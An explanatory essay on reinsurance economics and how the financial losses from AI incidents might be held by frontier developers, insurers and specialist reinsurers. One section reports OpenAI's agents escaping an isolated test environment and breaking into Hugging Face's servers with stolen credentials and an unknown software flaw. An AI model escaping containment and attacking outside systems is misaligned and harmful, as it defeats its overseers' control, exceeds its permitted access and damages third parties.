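# Reinsurance arbitrage as a model for who should hold AI incident losses

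## What reinsurance is and what makes a loss cheaper for one holder than another

Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies. An insurer pays a second company, the reinsurer, to take on part of any losses on the policies it has sold. The practice is centuries old. *The Breadth and Scope of the Global Reinsurance Market* (Federal Insurance Office, 2014), a US Treasury study, quotes a Norman maritime text of 1671 that allowed an underwriter who had promised more than he could pay to shift some of the risk to other insurers "upon the best terms he can". *Reinsurance Accounting & Strategy for the Actuary* (Cedar and Thompson, 2020) traces the first company to sell only reinsurance, Cologne Re, to the Hamburg fire of May 1842, which burned more than a third of the city in three days and cost more than the local insurance market could pay.

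Hamburg's insurers needed somebody to pay claims when they could not. Insurers also buy reinsurance because a reinsurer can sometimes carry the same risk for less money. Passing on a risk for that reason is called reinsurance arbitrage. The size and probability of the possible loss stay the same, and only the yearly cost of being ready to pay it depends on who holds the risk.

Any organisation that could suffer a rare and very large loss faces a similar choice between holding the loss and paying someone else to hold it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face this choice over AI incident losses, meaning money owed or lost because an AI system caused or enabled harm, including damages owed to outsiders. A specialist insurer (an insurer or pool set up mainly to carry one kind of risk) might hold these losses more cheaply than the developers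 can. That depends on why reinsurers can hold losses more cheaply, and on whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Premiums, reserves and capital

An insurer collects a premium from each policyholder and in return promises to pay certain losses up to the policy's limit. It backs this promise with reserves and capital. Reserves are money set aside for claims that the insurer expects or has already incurred. Capital is money held beyond the reserves so that the insurer can still pay when losses exceed expectations.

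*Reinsurance Explained* (Bible, 2025), a paper for the Australian Actuaries Institute, uses examples to show why an insurer needs both premiums and capital. Car crashes and burst pipes cost an insurer roughly the same amount every year, so it can set aside part of each premium and be fairly sure the money will be enough. The average cost of major hailstorms over Sydney is predictable over many decades, but the cost in any one year is very hard to predict. Only capital can cover that, and in most years it sits unused.

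Idle capital is expensive because an insurer has to keep its investors' money somewhere safe until a disaster happens. Cayman Finance's *What is reinsurance?*, an explainer from the Cayman Islands' finance industry, says that cash and low-yield securities may earn less than insurance investors expect. Premiums have to make up the shortfall. The cost of capital is this extra yearly return that investors require for putting money at risk, expressed as a percentage of that money.

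Most insurers belong to outside shareholders. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, and Bible notes that a mutual may not add a margin for profit. A captive is an insurer owned by the firm it insures.

An insurer that passes risk to a reinsurer is called the cedent. It remains fully liable to its customers, who have no contract with the reinsurer, even if the reinsurer refuses to pay or goes bankrupt.

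### Two ways to split a loss

In proportional reinsurance the two companies share premiums and losses in a fixed ratio. The Federal Insurance Office uses an insurer that sells policies for $20m and cedes 25% of them. The reinsurer receives $5m of the premiums. If claims then come to $12m, it pays $3m and the cedent pays $9m. (In practice the reinsurer also hands back a commission, to cover what the cedent spent on finding the customers.)

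Excess-of-loss reinsurance works more like a household policy with a large deductible. The insurer pays losses up to a threshold, called its retention, and the reinsurer pays losses above that, up to a limit. Large programmes stack several of these covers in layers. In one of Bible's illustrations, the insurer keeps the first $10m of any event, one layer covers the next $10m, another covers the $30m above that, and further layers reach up to $500m. If a storm cost $35m, the insurer would pay $10m, the lowest layer $10m and the next layer $15m. A $600m storm would exhaust every layer, and the insurer would also pay the last $100m.

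Excess of loss is the form of reinsurance relevant to AI. A large technology company can pay small claims out of revenue and has little reason to share them, but it would struggle to pay a rare, enormous one.

### How an insurer saves money by overpaying

A reinsurer charges more than the losses it expects to pay, so the cedent, the insurer buying the reinsurance, loses money on the contract on average. Cedar and Thompson give a small example in which buying it is still worthwhile. An insurer sells a policy for $1,200 against an expected loss of $1,000, and to be prudent it needs a $2,700 cushion in case the loss is larger. The expected profit provides $200 of the cushion, and investors provide the other $2,500. Of that, $2,000 is shareholders' money at 12% a year and $500 is debt at 4%, for a total cost of $260 a year.

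Now the insurer buys reinsurance for $45, three times the $15 the reinsurer expects to pay in claims. The insurer gives up the $30 difference in expected profit, but the contract replaces $500 of the cushion. After allowing for the lost profit, the insurer can raise $470 less from its own investors, who would have wanted about $49 a year for it. Giving up $30 to save $49 lowers the total cost to $241 and the average cost of the cushion from 9.6% to 8.9%.

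The numbers are invented, and the result depends on Cedar and Thompson's assumption that the reinsurer supplies $500 of protection for $30, or 6%, when the insurer's own investors would charge more than 10%. Arbitrage needs an explanation of why the reinsurer's money is cheaper.

### The price of carrying a risk

A simple formula separates the things that could differ between two holders of one risk:

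**premium = expected loss + expenses + (cost of capital × capital held) + tax + margin for uncertainty**

The expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size, summed over the possible sizes if there is more than one. Expenses cover staff, brokers and claims handling. The charge for capital pays investors for the money they have at risk, and tax takes a share of what they earn. The margin for uncertainty covers the chance that the estimate of the expected loss is wrong.

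This gives the price a holder needs to charge, but market prices vary around it. In a talk on reinsurance pricing from ICMIF, the federation of cooperative and mutual insurers, the speaker separates the cost of capital from a further profit margin, which shrinks when reinsurance capital is abundant and grows when it is scarce.

Suppose a frontier developer wants cover for $1 billion of liability to outsiders. Each year there is a 1% chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit, and otherwise there is no loss, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Assume expenses of $4 million, a cost of capital of 8% and, for now, no tax or margin for uncertainty. A holder with no other business must set aside the full $1 billion to be certain of paying.

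| Part of the premium | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1% × $1 billion | $10m |
| Expenses | assumed | $4m |
| Cost of capital | 8% × $1 billion | $80m |
| **Total before tax and margin** | | **$94m** |

The total is 9.4% of the limit and more than nine times the expected loss. Capital accounts for $80m of it. A holder that set aside no capital would need only $14m a year, but it would have almost nothing to pay with if the loss occurred. Nearly all the room for arbitrage is in the cost of capital, because every $100m of capital that a holder can safely do without reduces the yearly cost by $8m.

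The 1% is an assumption, because there is no long record of large AI losses from which to estimate it. The 8% has some support. *Reinsurance returns remain above capital costs as market conditions soften* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best put the reinsurance sector's average cost of capital at 8.23% for 2025 and 8.63% for the first quarter of 2026. Those figures cover investors' entire return, part of which a reinsurer earns by investing the capital it holds. *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (S&P Global Ratings, 2026) puts reinsurers' investment earnings at 3.5% to 4%, which would leave premiums to supply roughly 5% and lower the total to $64m. But AM Best's averages describe an established industry with many kinds of business, and investors would probably demand more from a new company that carried only AI liability. So 8% is a round number in a plausible range.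 At 8%, the total would fall to about $87m if the premium counted towards the $1 billion.

### Where a reinsurer's advantage comes from

Accounts of reinsurance usually give seven reasons why a reinsurer might carry a risk for less: scale, a more diverse portfolio, lighter regulation, less cautious reserves, lower tax, better data and expertise, and a greater appetite for risk. These affect different parts of the price, and some have a much larger effect than others.

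Scale mostly lowers expenses. Bible expects a reinsurer to have lower underwriting and staff costs than an insurer because it deals with a few hundred insurers rather than a million households. In the $1 billion example, this could save at most $4m.

A diverse portfolio reduces the capital a reinsurer needs, which is a large part of the cost of holding a risk. A company that covers Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and European hail does not need a separate fund for each, because they seldom all strike in the same year and the same capital can back many contracts. *LAM10020*, a page of guidance from the UK tax authority, gives this as the reason reinsurers can hold less regulatory capital against a risk than the primary insurer would. The reinsurance industry is also very large relative to any single contract. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026)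 puts the industry's capital at $688 billion, so a $1 billion loss would use about 0.15% of it.

Australian insurers hold A$34 billion of capital. Bible estimates that without reinsurance they would need at least A$57 billion to meet the regulatory minimum, and A$104 billion to keep the safety margin they have today. She argues that the additional capital would cost more than reinsurers charge, because reinsurers spread their risks around the world and investors in Australian insurers do not. Bible works for the reinsurance arm of Aon, a broker that makes money by arranging reinsurance, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute.

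Lighter regulation also reduces the capital, because the reinsurer's supervisor may require less of it for the same risk. The reinsurer may also hold smaller reserves for claims. Where the cedent's rules require it to assume the worst about future claims, a reinsurer under other rules may use a mid-range estimate and set aside less. Tax is a separate term in the formula, and it is smaller for a reinsurer based in a low-tax jurisdiction.

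Better data and expertise can reduce the margin for uncertainty. A reinsurer that sees claims from many insurers may know the odds of a loss better than any one of them. NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, lists acquiring expertise among seven common reasons for buying reinsurance. A buyer may also learn from the reinsurer how to prevent losses. Unlike the other advantages, this would lower the expected loss.

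Appetite for risk has a financial basis. S&P Global Ratings attributes strong investor demand for reinsurance risk to its low correlation with financial markets. A pension fund that already owns shares and bonds gains some protection from an investment that loses money only when a windstorm causes damage, and may accept a lower return on it than the shareholders of a single exposed insurer would. This lower return reduces the percentage in the formula, while diversification reduces the sum to which the percentage applies.

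### What "arbitrage" means here

To economists, arbitrage is a profit without risk, such as from buying and selling the same thing at once at two prices, and competition should quickly remove it. In *Premium Calculation Implications of Reinsurance Without Arbitrage*, Venter assumes that systematic arbitrage is impossible in a competitive market and uses this to rule out certain ways of setting premiums. The insurance trade uses the word more loosely. Artemis, a trade publication, has described insurers as profiting slightly from "the reinsurance arbitrage" when reinsurance capital costs less than their own.

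Arbitrage here has its looser sense of a difference in the cost of carrying the same risk. Both parties still bear risk. The reinsurer may lose the whole limit next year. The cedent has exchanged the risk of a large claim for the risk that the reinsurer will default, dispute the claim or pay slowly. Cedar and Thompson add that the cover may cost more at the next renewal or be unavailable.

A lower cost for the reinsurer does not guarantee a lower price for the buyer either. In 2025 the median reinsurer earned 16.3% on its shareholders' money, by AM Best's count, while those shareholders required 9.6%. Much of the advantage stayed with the reinsurers that year. Prices have since fallen, and S&P Global Ratings reported double-digit cuts across most major lines and regions at the 2026 renewals. The fall fits a theoretical result from Zhang, who proved that, under certain conditions, the reinsurance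 arrangement with the lowest total capital cost also gives policyholders the lowest total premium. Competition may need several years to produce that arrangement, as Zhang argued it tends to do.

### Real savings and savings that somebody else pays for

The price formula cannot show which of the seven advantages are real savings. Pooling is one, because two unrelated risks that share one stock of capital leave fewer dollars idle while keeping claimants as safe as before. Better knowledge is another, because a more accurate estimate removes padding that protected nobody. Preventing losses and lowering expenses also produce real savings.

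Moving a risk to a country with different rules can lower the cost of holding it without reducing the risk itself. Suppose the holder of the $1 billion cover moves to a country whose regulator requires only $500m of capital. The yearly cost drops from $94m to $54m, but the chance of a $1 billion loss is still 1%, and the holder now has only half the money needed to pay it. The claimants, or whoever rescues them, in effect pay for the saving. If the saving comes from lower taxes instead, the treasury pays for it.

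American life insurers did this on a large scale by ceding policies to captives within their own groups. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2014) estimated that accounting for the practice raised the industry's expected loss by at least $15.7 billion. State guaranty funds, which pay the customers of failed insurers, would pass that cost to taxpayers and to companies that had taken no part. The paper also allows for a benefit, because cheaper capital lets insurers sell more cover at lower prices. If a rule is too strict, avoiding it can free capital that was held unnecessarily, but this has to be shown for the particular rule. The gain from pooling unrelated risks does not depend on showing that a rule is too strict.

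Differences in how cautiously holders reserve and how much risk they accept may or may not reflect real savings. A reinsurer that reserves less because it has better evidence saves money, but one that does so out of optimism only postpones the cost. Likewise, an investor may accept a low return because the risk suits the rest of its portfolio, which is a real saving, or because it has not understood the risk.

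### The developer as cedent

In the comparison with AI, the frontier developer is the cedent, the specialist insurer is the reinsurer, and the people and firms that an AI system might harm are roughly the cedent's policyholders. The developer pays the insurer a premium, keeps the smaller losses and passes on a layer above them. Like a cedent, it stays liable to those harmed whether or not the insurer pays.

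AI incidents also produce a kind of loss that suits reinsurers fairly well. Rare and severe losses are the core business of reinsurers, who are used to risks that are hard to price. Clark (2021) describes a "pricing paradox": if an actuary can price a reinsurance contract precisely, the cedent will not want to buy it, because claims stable enough to price precisely are stable enough to keep. The risks that reach a reinsurer are therefore disproportionately hard to price, though AI liability is much harder than most.

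The parties fit the reinsurance model less well. Reinsurance, as the Federal Insurance Office defines it, requires a contract between at least two insurance companies and a set of underlying policies, but a developer is not an insurer and has issued no policies. An insurer chooses its risks, collects a premium for each, spreads them over many customers and caps what it owes with a limit, whereas a developer creates its risk by building and releasing a product and may owe damages that no contract caps. The developer could found a captive insurer to insure it and buy reinsurance from the specialist, and that contract would be reinsurance in the legal sense. The cost comparison would still be incomplete for the developer, because the $80m capital charge is the cost to a holder that sets aside $1 billion, and a developer that keeps the risk may set aside nothing.

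## Who pays for AI incidents today

Whoever an AI system harms bears the loss first, and continues to bear it unless an insurance policy, a contract or a court shifts it to someone else. A developer still carries the risk of having to pay, even if it has set aside no money.

Suppose a supplier's ordering system runs on a frontier model, and the model cancels every delivery to a car factory. The factory stops for a week, and its owner loses $50m of production. The owner's insurer may pay, though an ordinary property policy covers lost production only after physical damage, and nothing was damaged. An insurer that does pay takes over the owner's right to sue (subrogation) and can pursue the supplier. The supplier or its liability insurer can then try to recover the money from the model's developer. If they succeed, the developer's insurers pay up to their limits and its shareholders bear the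 rest.

### Contracts and courts

Contracts largely determine how the supplier and the developer split a loss. Software companies usually cap what they owe a business customer, often at about a year's fees. A supplier that spends $200,000 a year on a model might recover only $200,000 of the $50m.

Indemnities shift some losses from customers to developers. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's damages and legal bills for a defined kind of claim, and developers commonly give business customers one against copyright suits over a model's output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Their cost depends on how many customers are sued and how much those customers lose, neither of which Anthropic controls.

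A cap binds only the people who agreed to it. Outsiders can sue the developer for their full loss, but they generally have to show that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. That is difficult if a criminal misused the model or another company modified it. The law on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, is especially unsettled. Anthropic warned investors that agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that its contractual protections might not hold, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. This uncertainty also hurts victims, who may spend years in court and recover nothing.

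Taxpayers bear some of the loss too. They fund the emergency services, public hospitals and benefits that victims use, and governments rarely recover all of that money from whoever was responsible.

### Which ordinary policies might pay

Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance is the closest fit for a developer. It pays when a customer loses money because a technology product or service failed, so it would be the natural policy for the supplier's claim. It usually excludes injuries and physical damage, which fall under general liability insurance. General liability excludes purely financial losses, and the standard American form does not treat electronic data as property. If a model corrupts a hospital's records and a patient then receives a fatal dose, the developer may have to claim on both policies, and each insurer has a reason to argue that the other should pay.

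Cyber insurance mainly covers a company's own costs after an attack on its systems, such as hiring investigators, restoring data and replacing lost income. Many policies also cover claims from people whose data leaked. This coverage suits the victim of an AI-driven attack much better than the developer whose model carried it out.

Directors' and officers' insurance covers managers accused of misconduct, often by shareholders. Sellers reports that this insurance is getting more expensive for Anthropic. The coverage may protect executives whom investors accuse of hiding a safety problem, but it does little for the people hurt by the problem.

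Many policies do not mention AI, so they neither grant nor exclude cover for AI losses, and a claim depends on how a court applies the general wording. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies are still silent on AI, so cyber, E&O and third-party claims could all end in dispute. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, which can favour the policyholder. But the insurer has then taken on a risk it did not charge for, and it cannot easily tell how much of that risk it holds.

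Insurers have faced this problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American government attributed to Russia, spread through companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies, and its insurers replied that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers the following year. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had ordered its underwriters to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

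### How AI exclusions spread

Some insurers moved to exclude AI losses before facing a large disputed claim like Merck's. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion, form PC 51380, for its directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Under that wording, a bakery with a chatbot would lose a little cover, but a frontier developer would lose nearly all of it because developing AI is its business.

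The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators to let them sell policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers adopt, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. Form CG 40 47 removes generative AI from general liability cover for injury, property damage, defamation and wrongs similar to defamation. CG 40 48 removes it only from cover for defamation and similar wrongs, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies.

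A filed form shows that an insurer wants the option of excluding AI, but not how many policies contain the exclusion. Some companies also sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has covered underperforming AI since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's underwriters, began selling cover for AI malfunctions in 2025. These products mostly serve businesses that use AI or sell applications built on it, whose losses are smaller than those a frontier developer might cause. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and argues that AI is spreading too fast to wait that long.

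An exclusion doesn't reduce the harm. If the supplier's policy excludes AI, the supplier has to pay for the factory's lost week itself, and if the supplier goes bankrupt, the factory's owner bears the loss.

Some of the worst AI scenarios fell outside ordinary policies long before anyone wrote an AI exclusion:

- **War.** General liability policies exclude it. Since 2023 Lloyd's has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and such an attack could well use AI.
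- **Nuclear harm.** Standard American liability policies have excluded it since the early years of nuclear power, because a separate system of cover exists for reactors.
- **Infrastructure failure.** Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of the power grid, telephone networks or the internet's main connections when these are outside the policyholder's control.

Insurers exclude these events largely because a single one could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. A developer that bought every policy described here, all without AI exclusions, could still be uninsured if its model helped cause a regional blackout.

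### What Anthropic has told investors

The best public evidence on a frontier developer's own position comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, dated October 26. Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, in a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubted insurers' expertise.

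Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed in advance. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and it doesn't estimate how large one would be. It is better evidence about insurance, because the company didn't tell buyers that somebody else would pay, even though it was preparing the largest share sale on record and had good reason to reassure them.

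In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover the full amount, and Econofact, a site where economists explain policy questions, notes that nobody outside the company knows how much Anthropic paid from its own funds. The settlement concerned the company's own copying rather than anything its models did, so it does not help to estimate how often AI incidents will occur. But it was 50% larger than the $1 billion limit in the worked example, and shareholders bore at least part of it.

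Anthropic could afford to pay for AI incidents. At the end of September 2026 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion, according to *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the amended S-1 filing. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a similar figure, $131 billion, from the first version of the filing, and notes that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. The share sale in November then added about $79 billion before fees, based on the price and share count in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

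According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. Berkshire owns some of the world's largest reinsurers. This complicates the comparison with reinsurance, because a small Florida insurer buys protection from a company with far more money than it has, while Anthropic would struggle to find a specialist insurer with more cash than its own.

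The cash has other uses, though. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is almost seven times the cash and investments it held in September. The payments stretch over many years, but Ortutay reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months. People harmed by an AI incident have no special claim on the money, and a developer's ability to pay a very large judgment depends on how much remains when the judgment arrives.

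Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct alongside those of its shareholders. Under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce that duty, so it gives an injured outsider no additional right to payment.

### OpenAI's cover and self-insurance

Less is public about OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares. The main evidence is a 2025 *Financial Times* investigation. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon, according to unnamed people familiar with the company's policy. Another person said the amount was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI might cost. These accounts are more than a year old, and OpenAI may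 have bought more cover since.

Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, said in the same article that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that build models. A broker has little reason to exaggerate how hard insurance is to buy. He said insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised. Self-insurance can range from an entry in the company's accounts to a captive insurer, owned by the company, with its own capital and regulator. In every case, OpenAI's investors bear the loss. A captive could still help claimants if OpenAI could not legally take its money back, but money that managers could spend on data centres would offer little lasting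 protection.

In the worked example, suppose an incident causes $1 billion of harm to outsiders and the developer has a $300 million policy, the reported figure. Leaving aside legal fees and any deductible, the loss could fall on different parties in several ways.

| What happens | Victims and their insurers | Developer's insurers | Developer's shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court finds the developer not liable | $1,000m | $0 | $0 |
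| The victims settle for $400m and the policy pays in full | $600m | $300m | $100m |
| The developer owes everything and the policy pays in full | $0 | $300m | $700m |
| The developer owes everything and an exclusion applies | $0 | $0 | $1,000m |

The developer's insurers never pay more than 30% of the loss. Who pays the rest depends mostly on the courts. The last two rows assume the developer can pay what it owes.

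### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated computing environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

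Hugging Face was the first to bear a cost, because it had to deal with intruders in its own systems. Coverage of the case does not show how much it spent or whether OpenAI or any insurer has reimbursed it. The intrusion was close to the standard event that cyber insurance covers, so if Hugging Face had a policy, its insurer could have paid a claim and then sought the money from OpenAI.

OpenAI's own policies would be less likely to cover the incident. Tech E&O insurance typically covers a company when its product or service fails a customer, but these agents were in an internal test and had no customer. General liability insurance would be little help either, because the attack injured nobody and the standard form does not count data as property. OpenAI's policies may have broader wording, some of it perhaps negotiated with such an incident in mind, but on standard terms an insurer would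 have good grounds to refuse a claim.

OpenAI has had costs too. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. It now also has a lawsuit to defend. Unless an insurer has agreed to contribute, OpenAI's investors are paying for all of this.

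California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He alleges that this is a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights that everyone shares. Bonta blames the break-in on the lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and considers it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

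Bonta also described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). An insurer would want to know what each of the 80 cost and who paid. If most cost outsiders nothing, the count is better evidence of how the models behave than of the claims an insurer should expect.

The suit seeks a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. Insurance is unlikely to pay for either. Changing practices is an ordinary business expense, and California's Supreme Court held in *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992) that nobody can insure against having to return money wrongfully acquired. The state's Insurance Code also bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder caused wilfully, though not those caused by carelessness. Bonta's claim that OpenAI acted knowingly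 makes that bar more likely to apply.

Insurance may not cover even the cost of defending the suit. In 2022, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that Rite Aid's general liability insurer did not have to defend the pharmacy chain against Ohio counties' lawsuits over the opioid epidemic, because the counties wanted compensation for their own spending rather than for particular people's injuries. California's courts might decide OpenAI's case differently, and the outcome would depend on the wording of the company's policies.

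No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable, whether a developer creates a public nuisance by testing a dangerous model, or what profits it would have to surrender. Even if California won on every point, the remedies Boone describes would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need a settlement with OpenAI or a lawsuit of its own.

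## How reinsurers gain from lighter capital and reserve rules

OpenAI can decide for itself how much money to keep ready for a lawsuit, but an insurance company must hold at least the reserves and capital its regulator requires. These minimums differ between countries and even between American states, so two companies that promise to pay the same loss can have to hold different amounts against it. An insurer under strict rules can save money by passing the risk to a reinsurer under lighter ones.

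### How a $120m gap in capital saves $9.6m a year

Suppose an insurer has sold the $1 billion cover to a frontier developer. Its regulator lets it hold less capital than the full limit because its many policies are unlikely to all produce large claims in the same year. If the regulator requires $300m of capital for the cover, holding that capital at 8% costs $24m a year.

The insurer then buys reinsurance for the whole $1 billion. It must still pay the developer if the reinsurer fails to pay, so a very cautious regulator could make it keep the $300m anyway. The reinsurer would need capital too, so the contract would make the risk more expensive to carry. Regulators avoid this by giving credit for reinsurance. If the contract qualifies, the insurer can deduct the reinsured losses from the liabilities on its balance sheet, and it needs less capital for what remains.

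The reinsurer adds the liability to its own balance sheet, under its own regulator's rules. Suppose those rules require $180m.

| | Cedent keeps the risk | Reinsurer takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Required capital | $300m | $180m |
| Cost of capital at 8% | $24.0m | $14.4m |
| Expected loss | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Expenses | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| **Yearly cost** | **$38.0m** | **$28.4m** |

The cost falls by 8% of the $120m difference in capital, or $9.6m a year. The cedent gains if it pays less than $38m for the reinsurance, and the reinsurer gains if it receives more than $28.4m. At a price of $33.2m each would gain $4.8m, but the split depends on how many reinsurers compete for the business.

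The cedent usually has to keep some capital in case the reinsurer defaults. If its regulator required $20m for this, the cost would be $1.6m a year and the saving would fall to $8m.

Neither company holds enough capital against this contract to pay a full loss. The cedent would have had to take $700m from the capital behind its other policies, and the reinsurer would have to take $820m. Unless the reinsurer covers more unrelated risks than the cedent, the transfer leaves people harmed by an AI system less well protected.

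### What earns the credit

An American cedent can get credit by using a reinsurer licensed in its own state. But a licensed reinsurer follows much the same capital and reporting rules as the cedent, which leaves little regulatory gap to exploit. Reinsurers elsewhere offer larger savings, but the credit then depends on how far American regulators trust the reinsurer's home supervisor.

*International Reinsurance Landscape Overview for U.S. Life & Annuities* (Larochelle, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm EY for the Society of Actuaries, describes how foreign reinsurers can apply to post less collateral, meaning assets that the cedent can claim if the reinsurer does not pay. The NAIC, the state regulators' association, keeps lists of foreign jurisdictions whose supervision it has assessed, and reinsurers from the listed jurisdictions can apply. The glossary in *NAIC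 Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) separates two levels of recognition, "qualified" and "reciprocal".

| Where the reinsurer stands | Collateral needed for full credit |
|---|---|
| Licensed in the cedent's state | Normally none |
| Approved, from a reciprocal jurisdiction | None |
| Certified, from a qualified jurisdiction | Reduced |
| Anywhere else | Normally 100% of the reserve under American rules |

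The reciprocal jurisdictions are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland. The Cayman Islands have neither status. The EU has a similar test, called equivalence, which Bermuda has passed and Cayman chose not to seek.

A Cayman reinsurer can still earn its American client full credit by putting the collateral in an American trust. Or the client can keep the assets and credit the reinsurer with the returns, an arrangement called funds withheld. Either way, the collateral has to match the reserve but not the capital above it. Full collateral therefore does not eliminate the $9.6m saving in the example, which comes entirely from capital.

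### The second saving, from reserves

A reserve depends on assumptions about future claims, and regulators differ on how pessimistic those assumptions should be. Suppose the cedent's regulator requires the cedent to assume a 2% yearly chance of the $1 billion loss, while the reinsurer may use its best estimate of 1%. The cedent would have to reserve $20m and the reinsurer $10m. The premium pays for the expected loss of $10m, so the cedent's shareholders would have to supply the other $10m. At 8%, the reinsurer's lower reserve saves $0.8m a year, which brings the total saving to $10.4m.

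The reserve saving is small because the cover lasts only a year. If the developer paid in advance for ten years of cover, with the limit restored after any loss, the reserves would be about $200m and $100m before allowing for interest. The $100m difference would save $8m in the first year, almost as much as the difference in capital saves, and less each year as the contract ran down.

Life insurance and annuity contracts often last for decades, so assumptions about investment returns matter too. To pay $100m in 20 years, an insurer that expects to earn 4% a year needs about $46m today, while one that expects 6% needs about $31m. Larochelle and colleagues report that offshore rules often allow more freedom to hold higher-yielding assets, such as private loans. The contracts American insurers most often send abroad are long-term, are paid for up front, and require reserves larger than the insurer's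 own estimate of what it will owe.

Collateral rules can cancel this second saving. In the one-year example, a Cayman reinsurer might need a reserve of only $10m under its own rules but would still have to post $20m for the cedent to get full credit. The reinsurer could cover the $10m gap with a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay on demand. If the bank charged 1% a year, the fee would be $0.1m, compared with the $0.8m that shareholders would want for providing the same sum. A reinsurer from a reciprocal jurisdiction needs no collateral.

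### Life insurers that reinsured themselves

Koijen and Yogo's *Shadow Insurance* (*Econometrica*, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on how much these differences are worth. It examines American life insurers that ceded policies to reinsurers within their own groups. Because the risk never left the group, pooling it with unrelated risks cannot explain the savings. The main remaining explanations are capital and reserve rules, and tax.

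The practice began with two changes in regulation. From 2000, new NAIC rules called XXX and AXXX forced life insurers to hold much larger reserves against certain policies. In 2002 South Carolina began letting life insurers set up captives that were exempt from these rules, and other states copied it. Vermont required some captives to have only $250,000 of shareholders' money.

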